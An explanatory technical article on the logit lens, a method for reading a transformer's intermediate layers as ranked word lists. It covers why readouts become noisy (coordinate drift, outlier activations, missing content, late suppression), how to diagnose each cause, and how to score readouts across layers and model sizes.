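# Choosing layers for logit-lens readouts and measuring their reliability across model sizes

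## Reading a transformer's intermediate layers as words

The logit lens is a method for reading a language model's intermediate layers as words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and converts only the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, turning a few thousand numbers into a ranked list of words. nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, still use it, partly because it requires no extra training.

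The quality of the list depends heavily on the layer. In many models, the early layers give punctuation and word fragments, while the last few give mostly the word the model is about to output. So anyone using the lens has to pick a range of layers and needs some reason to trust the words that appear there.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist studied, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rarer words take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum". The logit lens can only return single tokens, so a concept without its own token appears as a fragment at best.

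The model turns each token into a vector of fixed width: 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, 2,560 in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small chat model from Google. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. The update has two sources. Attention brings in information from the same and earlier positions in the text (never from later ones), and a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Neither one replaces the vector. The running total at a position is the *residual stream*. If $h_\ell$ is its value after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer adds, then

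$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

(Through attention, $F_\ell$ also depends on the residual stream at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.)

Two operations follow the last layer. The *final normalization* rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The *unembedding* then multiplies the result by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector, so a token scores highly when the vector points along its row. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model makes this prediction at every input position, but only the last one determines the next token of a reply.

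*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as holding little more than the current token's identity at the first layer, and as a state from which the next token follows directly at the last layer. The logit lens is a way to examine the layers in between.

### The logit lens

Since every layer adds to one vector of constant width, $h_\ell$ has the same shape at layer 5 as at the final layer, and $W_U$ accepts either. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, put the method this way: one treats an intermediate vector as though it came from the final layer. In symbols,

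$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

A matching shape only guarantees that the multiplication is possible. Whether the answer means anything is another matter, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a derivation that makes the assumption visible. Applying the update rule repeatedly, the final state of a model with $L$ layers is

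$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The model computes its real output from this whole expression. The logit lens sets the sum to zero, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This approximation is reasonable when the remaining updates are small or mostly strengthen tokens that already score well, but poor when later layers make large, systematic changes to the vector.

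The transformer architecture does not guarantee that the lens will give meaningful readouts at intermediate layers. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. The model would lose no information and make identical predictions, but the lens would return nonsense at every intermediate layer. Two things make this less likely in practice. Each layer computes $x + f(x)$, which makes leaving the vector alone very easy to learn, so the coordinates tend to stay the same unless there is a reason to change them. Developers also usually train transformers with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. These arguments only make it plausible that the lens works, and nostalgebraist acknowledged that they did not explain everything in the GPT-2 results.

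Published versions of the formula differ in how they handle normalization. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applies the model's own final normalization at every layer, as above. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives $W_U h_\ell$ without normalization, and the 2020 plots used normalized vectors without the learned weights. Dividing a vector by its size changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order, while the learned weights can change both. Two people can therefore apply the logit lens to the same layer and get somewhat different lists of tokens.

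The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) are corrected versions of the logit lens. They transform $h_\ell$ before the final normalization to compensate for differences between layer $\ell$'s coordinates and the last layer's. Each model needs its own fitted transform, which is one reason Lincroft and colleagues kept the plain logit lens for their browser tool.

### A readout grid

A *readout* is the ranked list of vocabulary tokens from one layer at one token position, and a token's *rank* is its place in that list. Lincroft and colleagues show a readout from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, at the token "Tower", the plain logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. A display with only the top token would omit "Paris", the eventual answer.

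Stacking the readouts for one position gives a column. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a set of course materials on interpretability, illustrates this with "Miles Davis plays the", where the top token goes from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn" at two successive steps, then "trumpet". Putting the columns for all positions side by side gives a grid.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) prints such a grid for Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The excerpt below shows the top words for the last four tokens at selected layers. The words come from the J-lens, which finds some content earlier than the plain lens does, but the grid is read the same way for both.

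| Layer | *state* | *containing* | *Dallas* | *is* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output | of | the | , | Austin |
| 31 | of | Arizona | is | Austin |
| 28 | Pennsylvan… | Arizona | Texas | Dallas |
| 25 | of | Arizona | Dallas | Texas |
| 23 | Michigan | Florida | Dallas | Illinois |
| 17 | counties | municipali… | Dallas | Illinois |
| 9 | government | furthermor… | Dallas | (backslash) |

The top row shows the model's actual prediction at each position: "of" after "state", "the" after "containing", and so on. The last column produces the answer. At layer 9 it holds a stray symbol, and by layer 17 it holds a word of roughly the right kind, though for the wrong state. The top word is "Texas" at layer 25, "Dallas" for the next five layers, and "Austin" at layer 31.

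The top five words show more than the top word alone. "Austin" enters the top five of the last column at layer 26, well before it comes first. In the "Dallas" column, "Texas" is among the top five from layer 6, although the top word is still "Dallas" at layer 27. "Texas" is an *intermediate concept*, which the model has to work out to reach "Austin" but does not output.

The plain logit lens would have shown much less of this. Zahedi and colleagues compared the two lenses on the 25 questions of this type that the model answered correctly. At the city token, the state's name entered the top five at a median of layer 7 with the J-lens and layer 22 with the logit lens. The difference was smaller at the last token, where it entered at layer 23 with the J-lens and layer 25 with the logit lens.

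Layer numbers are of little use for comparing models with different numbers of layers, so researchers often convert them to *relative depth*, the layer's position as a fraction of the total. In a 34-layer model, layer 25 is at about 74% and layer 7 is at about 21%. Zahedi and colleagues number the input row 0, while nostalgebraist numbered the first layer 0, and confusing the two shifts the relative depth by 8 percentage points in a 12-layer model. A *layer band* is the contiguous range of layers that a researcher chooses to read. Barez and colleagues cite a band of roughly 38–92% of the depth as the most informative one for J-lens readouts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a range that Anthropic treats as the model's "workspace". The same percentages would cover about layers 13 to 31 in Gemma-3-4B-it, but whether they carry over between models has to be tested.

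### GPT-2 in 2020, other models in 2021

The original post used the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters (learned weights) and 48 layers, and ran it on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. According to nostalgebraist, the guesses generally start as nonsense, then become shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then improve, though some of these phases are sometimes absent. Many early guesses were wrong but plausible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout was "oreceptor" before it changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" and later a comma, where the real text has "billion".

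The distribution was often close to its final form long before the last layer. To show this, nostalgebraist tracked the rank of the model's final top token at each layer and the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between each layer's readout and the final output. In most cases, the uncertainty had dropped sharply by the middle layers, even where the top candidates were not yet in their final order.

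More surprisingly, the readout after the very first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input, rather than shifting gradually from one to the other across the layers. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence isn't a true distance, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret, and nostalgebraist added plots that also measured everything against the input. In these plots, the input token dropped quickly but often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. Some trace of the input therefore remained, which softened the original claim.

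A readout at one position can miss information that the model holds at another. In one test case, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". At the position where it made this prediction, however, the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. The information was available at the earlier occurrence of the word, but a readout of only the middle layers at the predicting position would not have shown that the model was about to use it.

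These demonstrations used a handful of passages in one model and included no scores over a large body of text. In May 2021 nostalgebraist announced a follow-up notebook that tried the lens on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and GPT-Neo, an open family of models from the research group EleutherAI. The plain lens still gave readable results on GPT-2 models of several sizes, but Belrose and colleagues recount that it failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo family. Parameter count alone can't explain the difference, since the two families overlap in size.

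The notebook also contained a changed decoder, which nostalgebraist said helped dramatically with some models. It skips the layers in between but keeps the last one:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell))\big).$$

Running $h_\ell$ through the model's final layer before decoding makes sense if most of the conversion into output coordinates happens in that layer. But the readout then reflects both the content of $h_\ell$ and the final layer's computation on a kind of input it never received in training. Belrose and colleagues judged this method only partly successful. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, even it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

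"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also found that the plain lens worked poorly on two later models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of these models, the top token was often the input token, the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2. I would put more weight on this than on any single failure, because it means even the kind of information in a readout can differ between models.

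### Which layers, and how would one know?

The history leaves two practical questions: which layers should one read, and how would one know that the readout is right?

Researchers have often chosen layers by eye. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, covers only the last ten layers because the romanized word pieces of interest are legible there in examples. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that in Llama, tokens from the middle layers onward are more interpretable than those from the early layers. Both are reasonable places to start, but a range of layers chosen because it shows the expected words can't count as independent evidence that the words are there. A range that works in one model may also be wrong for another.

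A legible readout can still mislead. When Llama-2 models translate "fleur" from French into Chinese, the intermediate readouts contain English words. This could mean that the model passes through English on the way to Chinese. The Northeastern materials raise another possibility: $W_U$ is learned from mostly English data, so it may turn almost any vector into English tokens. The readouts alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

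Zahedi and colleagues tested a related problem in the Dallas example. "Texas" is readable at the city token and, later, at the last token. When they swapped the state for another one at the city token, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last token worked in at most 8%. Both readouts were accurate in that "Texas" could be recovered from the vector, but the model went on to use it to find the capital only at the city token. "Texas" would count as an error in both places by the more modest standard of matching the model's final prediction.

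## What makes a layer's readout clean or noisy

A bad readout lists word fragments or words unrelated to the text, and it looks much the same whatever the cause. The layer may store the right content along directions that the unembedding assigns to other words. A few very large coordinates may dominate the rest of the vector. The model may not have computed the content yet, or may hold it in a form that no row of $W_U$ picks up. Near the output, the predicted next token may have pushed the content down the list.

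### Coordinate drift

A layer can hold the right information and still give the wrong readout, as in a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream and two tokens. The unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Rome" is (0, 1), so each token's score is one of the coordinates. If a middle layer stores "Paris" along (0, 1), its state on a text about Paris might be (0.1, 1). The logit lens then gives "Paris" a score of 0.1 and "Rome" a score of 1, so the readout is "Rome". Swapping the two coordinates gives (1, 0.1), which reads as "Paris".

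The toy model can still answer correctly, because a later layer can add (0.9, −0.9) to the state, turning (0.1, 1) into (1, 0.1). This update is part of the sum that the logit lens sets to zero.

*Coordinate drift* occurs when a model stores the same content along different directions at different layers. Belrose and colleagues call it representational drift, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it as the limitation of the plain lens. Belrose and colleagues measured it in EleutherAI's Pythia 12B by computing each layer's covariance matrix (how its coordinates vary together across many tokens) and comparing the matrices, ignoring overall size. After they removed two outlier coordinates, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. In several models, the last layer's matrix also differed sharply from the ones just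 before it, so a lens that assumes last-layer coordinates may be somewhat wrong even quite late in the network.

Covariance doesn't describe individual concepts, but Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 of them, such as formality and credibility, through 29 models. For each concept, Henry averaged the residual stream separately over matched sentences that did and did not express it, and used the difference as the concept's direction at a given layer. Henry then compared the directions at the start and end of a zone of layers where the two sets of sentences separate most clearly. The mean cosine was 0.285, where 1 means an unchanged direction and 0 a perpendicular one. Estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.970. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 concept-model pairs.

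This is good evidence that directions change a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the change harms a logit-lens readout. Henry compared layers with each other, not with the unembedding, and did not measure whether a direction persists to the output. A cosine of 0.285 is also far above the typical value of about 0.016 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If the later direction matched a row of $W_U$, the rotation would reduce that token's score by about 70%. Whether the token still ranked first would depend on what else was in the vector.

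In Henry's tests, reading at a later layer helped, but the layer where the direction stops turning had no special value. Probes (small classifiers trained on a layer's vectors) taken just after the zone beat probes from the point of greatest separation in 69.2% of pairs. They beat probes from other layers at matched depth in only 53.3%, which is no better than chance.

High similarity between neighboring layers can hide drift too. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on all of a model's layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a vector into a small number of recurring features. Adjacent layers' vectors were fairly similar, and more so in larger models, so the researchers expected features to stay active from layer to layer. On individual prompts, however, most features were active at only one layer. This could be drift, in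 which the same content moves to new directions, or each layer could be replacing some content with new content.

The size of the problem probably varies between models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the plain lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. This could be because GPT-2 small has little drift to correct, or because the correction was poorly fitted.

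### Normalization and outlier dimensions

The residual stream gets longer with depth, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* confirmed over 10 million tokens. One might expect this to spoil a lens built for the last layer's long vectors, but the final normalization removes the difference. In Llama and Qwen models it has the form

$$\text{norm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{s(h)}, \qquad s(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2},$$

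where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\gamma_i$ is a learned weight. GPT-2 and Pythia use a version that first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. In both versions, doubling every coordinate also doubles the divisor $s(h)$, and the result stays the same (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Growth in length alone therefore leaves the readout untouched.

When a few coordinates grow much more than the rest, normalization shrinks the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found single coordinates thousands of times larger than the typical one. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,622 and the median was 0.2. That model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so one value of 2,622 raises $s(h)$ to at least $2{,}622/\sqrt{4{,}096}$, or about 41. An ordinary coordinate of 0.2 then shrinks to 0.005 before $\gamma$ is applied.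 If all the coordinates were of ordinary size, that coordinate would be near 1 after normalization.

To see what this does to the word list, write out the score of token $t$:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{1}{s(h)} \sum_i W_{t,i}\,\gamma_i\,h_i.$$

A large divisor pulls the scores together, which flattens the probabilities but doesn't change the order of the tokens. The order can change because the huge coordinate also adds its own term to each token's score. If $W_U$ gives that coordinate appreciable weight, this term outweighs all the others, and the tokens with a large entry for that coordinate rank first regardless of the text.

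Flattening without reordering happens in practice, and models appear to use it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) shows that roughly the last dozen of GPT-2 small's 768 directions have almost no effect on any token's score. Certain neurons in the last layers write large values into those directions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) shows that increasing one such neuron's activity makes the normalizer grow and the output less confident, while barely changing the order of the tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) finds that the neurons remain in GPT-2 models retrained to run without normalization, but ablating them hardly changes the loss, which is consistent with their acting through normalization. A layer's readout can therefore be nearly flat and still rank the tokens well, in which case ranks are safer to use than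 probabilities.

Massive activations affect only a few places in the grid. In 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, Sun and colleagues found these activations in two fixed coordinates of LLaMA2-7B, at the first token and at the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token. Larger and later models, including LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, also had them at other punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". They appeared abruptly, at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, and stayed nearly constant until about layer 30 of 32.

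The huge values shrink in the last few layers, so the final normalization seldom receives them at full size when the model runs normally. The logit lens applies that normalization in the middle of the network, where the values are largest. A nonsensical column under the first token of a prompt is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the grid.

Some models also have *outlier features*, coordinates that are large at many tokens instead of a handful. These features could disturb a whole layer's readouts. By a standard definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 of them in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none in the same coordinates as the massive activations. Belrose and colleagues removed two outlier coordinates in Pythia 12B that first appear at layer 4. These might be either outlier features or massive activations, because one very large value in a long sequence is enough to dominate a covariance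 matrix.

Training does not seem to eliminate massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them in Qwen3-4B to one layer, after which the residual stream carries them forward. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent them by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. The outlier reappeared inside that channel, at the start token as usual, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger. If this holds for large models, outliers will tend to appear in the vector that a lens decodes.

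### Missing content and unreadable content

Sometimes a readout has no sensible words because the model hasn't done enough processing yet. In the first layers, it has not even combined the pieces of each word in the prompt. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, copied activations between paired runs of Llama2-7B and found that this step happens at layer 1 for English. Attention passes along information about the earlier pieces of a word, and the multilayer perceptron combines it with the last piece. Anything that depends on the meaning of the whole word has to come after that.

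Early readouts look close to random. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top tokens in early layers mostly come from outside the 1,000 most frequent. This is probably because most of the vocabulary does too. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would fall outside the top 1,000 98% of the time. The paper attributes the pattern to the lens failing to decode what the early layers hold, but a random-looking list can't show whether there was anything to decode.

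A probe can help show whether information is missing from a layer or is present in a form the logit lens doesn't read. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) examined a model that had to count items in a prompt. Linear probes recovered the count almost perfectly from the vectors at the listed items, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). On the same vectors, the logit lens gave the right number only 23.4% of the time at its best layer, layer 21. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the vectors were averages over several positions, which the model never decodes. The lens did better at the last token, where the model produces its answer, reaching 41.6%. Still, the gap at the items is too wide to be explained by a missing count. The count was linearly readable there, but it did not lie along the rows of $W_U$ for the digits.

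The broadest test of this kind, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), steered models with *function vectors*. Nadaf made each vector by averaging the residual stream at the last token of prompts with five worked examples of a task, then subtracting the average for the same questions without examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream of a bare question often makes the model do the task. The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals and first letters, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf then checked whether the logit lens ranked the right answer among the top ten tokens at any layer of the bare question.

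Across 72 combinations of task and model, steering and the lens both passed a threshold of 10% in 58, and neither did in one. In ten others, steering worked but the lens showed almost nothing. The lens showed the answer while steering failed in only three, although Nadaf had expected to find tasks like this.

Nadaf tried two stronger decoders on such cases. The first, a simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, brought only one of 14 cases over the threshold (this comparison counted cases slightly differently). The second was a two-layer neural network trained to name the answer and tested on questions it hadn't seen. Such a network can score well by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf trained a control on the same vectors with the answers shuffled among the questions. The real network beat the control by the required 5 percentage points or more in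 five of the ten cases.

The table lists all ten, sorted by how often the model answered the question correctly without help. The steering figure is for the best-performing prompt wording, and all values are percentages.

| Model and task | Unaided answer | Steered answer | Logit lens, top ten | Probe, top ten | Control, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 41 | 100 | 8.1 | 91.2 | 34.6 |
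| Llama instruct, first letter | 27 | 96 | 4.7 | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| Llama base, first letter | 17 | 46 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 30.9 |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 9 | 44 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama base, capital | 8 | 88 | 5.6 | 39.6 | 12.5 |
| Gemma instruct, object color | 6 | 90 | 5.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
| Llama base, category | 4 | 40 | 2.3 | 44.1 | 18.4 |
| Llama base, object color | 3 | 48 | 2.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
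| Mistral instruct, capital | 2 | 54 | 5.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral instruct, object color | 2 | 88 | 7.1 | 88.2 | 98.5 |

The object-color rows show why the control was necessary. The probe's ten guesses include the correct color 88% of the time, but the control does better even though it has nothing real to learn. The answers include only about eight colors, so any list of ten guesses is very likely to include the right one.

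Nadaf concludes that function vectors act through information the unembedding can't decode. The first column suggests that in many of the cases, the function vector may instead cause the model to compute an answer it would not otherwise have computed, so the original vectors held no answer for the lens to miss. In seven of the ten cases, the model answered fewer than 10% of the bare questions. If Llama base rarely gives the capital when asked, there is little reason to expect the lens to find the capital in its layers. For Llama base on categories, also one of the ten, steering averaged 8.5% over the eight wordings, which is below the study's own threshold for counting a case as steerable.

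The other decoders' failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Nadaf's tuned lens handles each coordinate separately, so it can't exchange two coordinates, which was the whole correction in the Paris example. Its failure therefore doesn't rule out drift, although Nadaf considers the lens's simplicity a strength because it makes the test conservative. The probe can also fail when the answer is readable. On capitals in Gemma base, the logit lens found the answer 93.3% of the time and the probe never did, probably because nearly every country has its own capital, so the probe had to predict cities that had never been a correct answer in its training.

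Gemma's results on first letters are the most convincing case. The model often got the letters right unaided, and although they did not appear in the lens readout, the probe could decode them at layer 38 of 42 with a wide margin over its control. So content can be present without appearing in the lens readout, but the study does not establish how common this is. By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the plain logit lens strongly predicts where steering works. The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, since the lens and steering agreed in 59 of Nadaf's 72 combinations.

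### The last layers

Near the output, by contrast, the lens works well, but it mostly shows the next token. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) offer an explanation as part of their proposal that transformers process text in four overlapping stages. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens of text.

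The experiments began by deleting layers or swapping adjacent ones. Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, was catastrophic. In the middle of the network, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy after the same operations, and swapping did less harm than deleting. This is consistent with modest drift between neighboring layers, since a layer that still works one position earlier or later must be able to use the coordinates there.

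In the first proposed stage, the model joins tokens into words and names. In the second, it builds up features of the text, such as facts about the people and places mentioned. Logit-lens readouts move very little toward the final prediction during this second stage, even though other groups' probes and patching experiments detect a lot of computation. In the third, which starts at about the midpoint, the model converts these features into candidates for the next token, and the readouts begin to approach the output quickly. In the fourth, the last few layers sharpen the result by removing whatever no longer helps.

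The evidence for the two later stages comes from individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active, and multiplying that vector by $W_U$ shows which tokens it favors. *Prediction neurons* strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, while *suppression neurons* strongly lower them. Across 11 models, prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and peaked at about 85% of the depth. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumbered prediction neurons, and the multilayer perceptrons made their largest updates. An intermediate concept can therefore fall in rank either because other tokens' scores rise above its own or because the model lowers its score.

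Details differ between model families. These neurons are several times denser in Phi models than in GPT-2 or Pythia. Swapping the last two layers severely degrades Pythia's predictions but leaves GPT-2's mostly intact. In some Pythia models the readout becomes less certain at the very end, so "sharpening" isn't always the right word. Lad and colleagues describe the evidence as tentative and the boundaries as fuzzy. Their averages over many tokens may also hide different patterns for particular kinds of token.

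Using the stages to explain the lens is also somewhat circular, because Lad and colleagues measured progress toward the prediction with the logit lens and identified the neurons through $W_U$. If a middle layer held a prediction in drifted coordinates, both measures would miss it, and the second stage would appear to contain less of the prediction than it does. This problem affects the results for the last layers less, because the coordinates there are closest to those $W_U$ decodes.

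*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to use a certain word, gives an example of late displacement. In a 28-layer model, the forbidden word's probability stays near zero through layer 21 and then climbs. It keeps rising when the model disobeys. When the model obeys, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then drops, so a readout of only the last layer would miss this peak. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for a similar loss of correct answers in letter-counting tasks. It takes readouts before the attention step and before the multilayer perceptron in each layer to see which of the two lowers the answer's score.

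Methods other than the lens also work best before the final layers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) used probes to detect signs of faulty reasoning, and selected layers 13 to 16 of 32 when any layer was allowed. These probes don't depend on the unembedding's coordinates, so their better results in the middle layers suggest that the late layers contain less of this kind of content, not merely that the lens displays it badly. The extent of this range has to be measured separately in each model.

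### Telling the causes apart

A programming mistake is worth ruling out first. At the last layer, the logit lens should reproduce the model's output distribution exactly, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* verifies for each prompt. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is the final normalization, which the code may have applied twice or not at all.

Outliers are the next easiest to check for. You can print the largest coordinates at each position and calculate their share of the vector's squared length. If one or two make up nearly all of it, you can leave those positions out, or zero those coordinates in the copy of the vector used for the readout. Zeroing them in the running model is not safe. When Sun and colleagues zeroed four such values in LLaMA2-7B, its performance collapsed, whereas fixing them at their average values changed almost nothing. If the same words come up on unrelated texts but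 no coordinate stands out, the layer may instead have a constant preference for certain tokens, in which case the remedy is to subtract an average.

Distinguishing drift from missing content requires a second decoder. A linear probe with a shuffled-label control is a reasonable choice if the answers in the test set also occur in the training set. If the probe can decode the content and the lens cannot, the content is present but in the wrong directions, and a learned linear correction may recover it. The correction is most likely to work if the plain lens can read the same content at a later layer, because the model then evidently moves it into output coordinates. A correction trained to match the final output is unlikely to recover content that never reaches that output. If only a nonlinear probe can decode the content, a linear correction will not be enough.

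When the probe fails too, the wrong or absent answer may reflect what the model computed, or the probe itself may be faulty. Checking whether the model can answer the question at all tests the first explanation, and trying the probe at a layer where the lens works tests the second. If the model can answer and the probe works at that layer, the content probably isn't in the vector being read, so changing the layer or token position is more likely to help than improving the lens.

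Late displacement is visible when a word's rank is followed across layers. If the word rises in rank and then falls as the output token rises, it was readable in earlier layers, and the remedy is to end the layer band before the drop. Correcting the coordinates won't recover the word, because by that point the model has started to replace it.

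## How to score a readout

A researcher can check a few readouts by eye, but comparing layers, lenses or models requires a numerical score. Some scores measure how closely the readout matches the model's final output. Others measure how high the readout ranks a word that should appear in it. A layer can score well on one kind and badly on the other.

### The formulas

Let $q_\ell$ be the probability distribution that a readout gives at layer $\ell$, and $p$ the model's final output at the same position. *Next-token agreement* is the share of $N$ test positions where the two have the same top token:

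$$A_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v q_{\ell,n}(v) = \arg\max_v p_n(v)\big].$$

It ignores everything below first place. The KL divergence covers the whole distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)$ is zero only when the final output distribution $p$ and the readout $q_\ell$ match exactly, and it has no upper limit. The largest penalties come from tokens that are likely in the final output but unlikely in the readout. Exchanging $p$ and $q_\ell$ gives a different number, so a KL score is hard to interpret unless its author states the order. For a single generated token $y$, the cross-entropy $-\log q_\ell(y)$ similarly penalizes a readout that gives $y$ low probability.

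Scoring an intermediate concept $c$ requires knowing in advance which word to look for. Its rank is one plus the number of tokens that score higher, and the *mean reciprocal rank* averages the inverse over $N$ prompts:

$$r_\ell(c) = 1 + \big|\{v : q_\ell(v) > q_\ell(c)\}\big|, \qquad \mathrm{MRR}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\ell,n}(c_n)}.$$

MRR gives almost all its credit to ranks near the top of the list. A rank of 3 on each of three prompts gives 0.33, and so does a rank of 1 on one prompt and 1,000 on the other two. Reporting the median rank or the share of prompts with the concept in the top ten distinguishes these cases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that in models with RMS normalization, the ranking depends only on the inner product of the state with one fixed direction per token.

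*Confidence* has two common definitions. Over the full vocabulary, it is the probability of the top token, whatever that token is. Over a restricted answer set $S$, it is the probability of an answer $a$ after rescaling:

$$C_{\text{full}} = \max_v q_\ell(v), \qquad C_S(a) = \frac{q_\ell(a)}{\sum_{a' \in S} q_\ell(a')}.$$

With two answers, A and B, the restricted version depends only on the difference between their scores, so it can give high confidence even when both answers have negligible probability. If A has a probability of 0.0009 and B has 0.0001, the restricted confidence in A is 90%, although 99.9% of the probability lies elsewhere. Reporting the total probability of both answers alongside it avoids this problem.

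Readout features can also be useful without a target concept. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. The inputs included the entropy of each layer's readout (how spread out its probabilities are) and the rank of the generated token. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, did no better than the plain logit lens. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time with the tuned lens and 78.2% with the logit lens, compared with 69.9% for always giving the more common label.

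### Why the scores disagree

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model outputs "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and three layers give the readouts below.

| | Final output | Concept layer | Late layer | Empty layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
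| "spider" | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "8" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| "6" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| "the" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Agrees with output | | no | yes | no |
| KL divergence | | 2.36 | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| Reciprocal rank of "spider" | | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full-vocabulary confidence | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in "8" over {6, 8} | | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The concept layer has the worst KL divergence of the three layers, worse than a layer that would return "the" on any text. Choosing layers by KL divergence or next-token agreement would discard the only layer that shows how the model reached its answer. Full-vocabulary confidence is high in all three, and restricted-vocabulary confidence is the same for the concept layer and the layer that returns "the".

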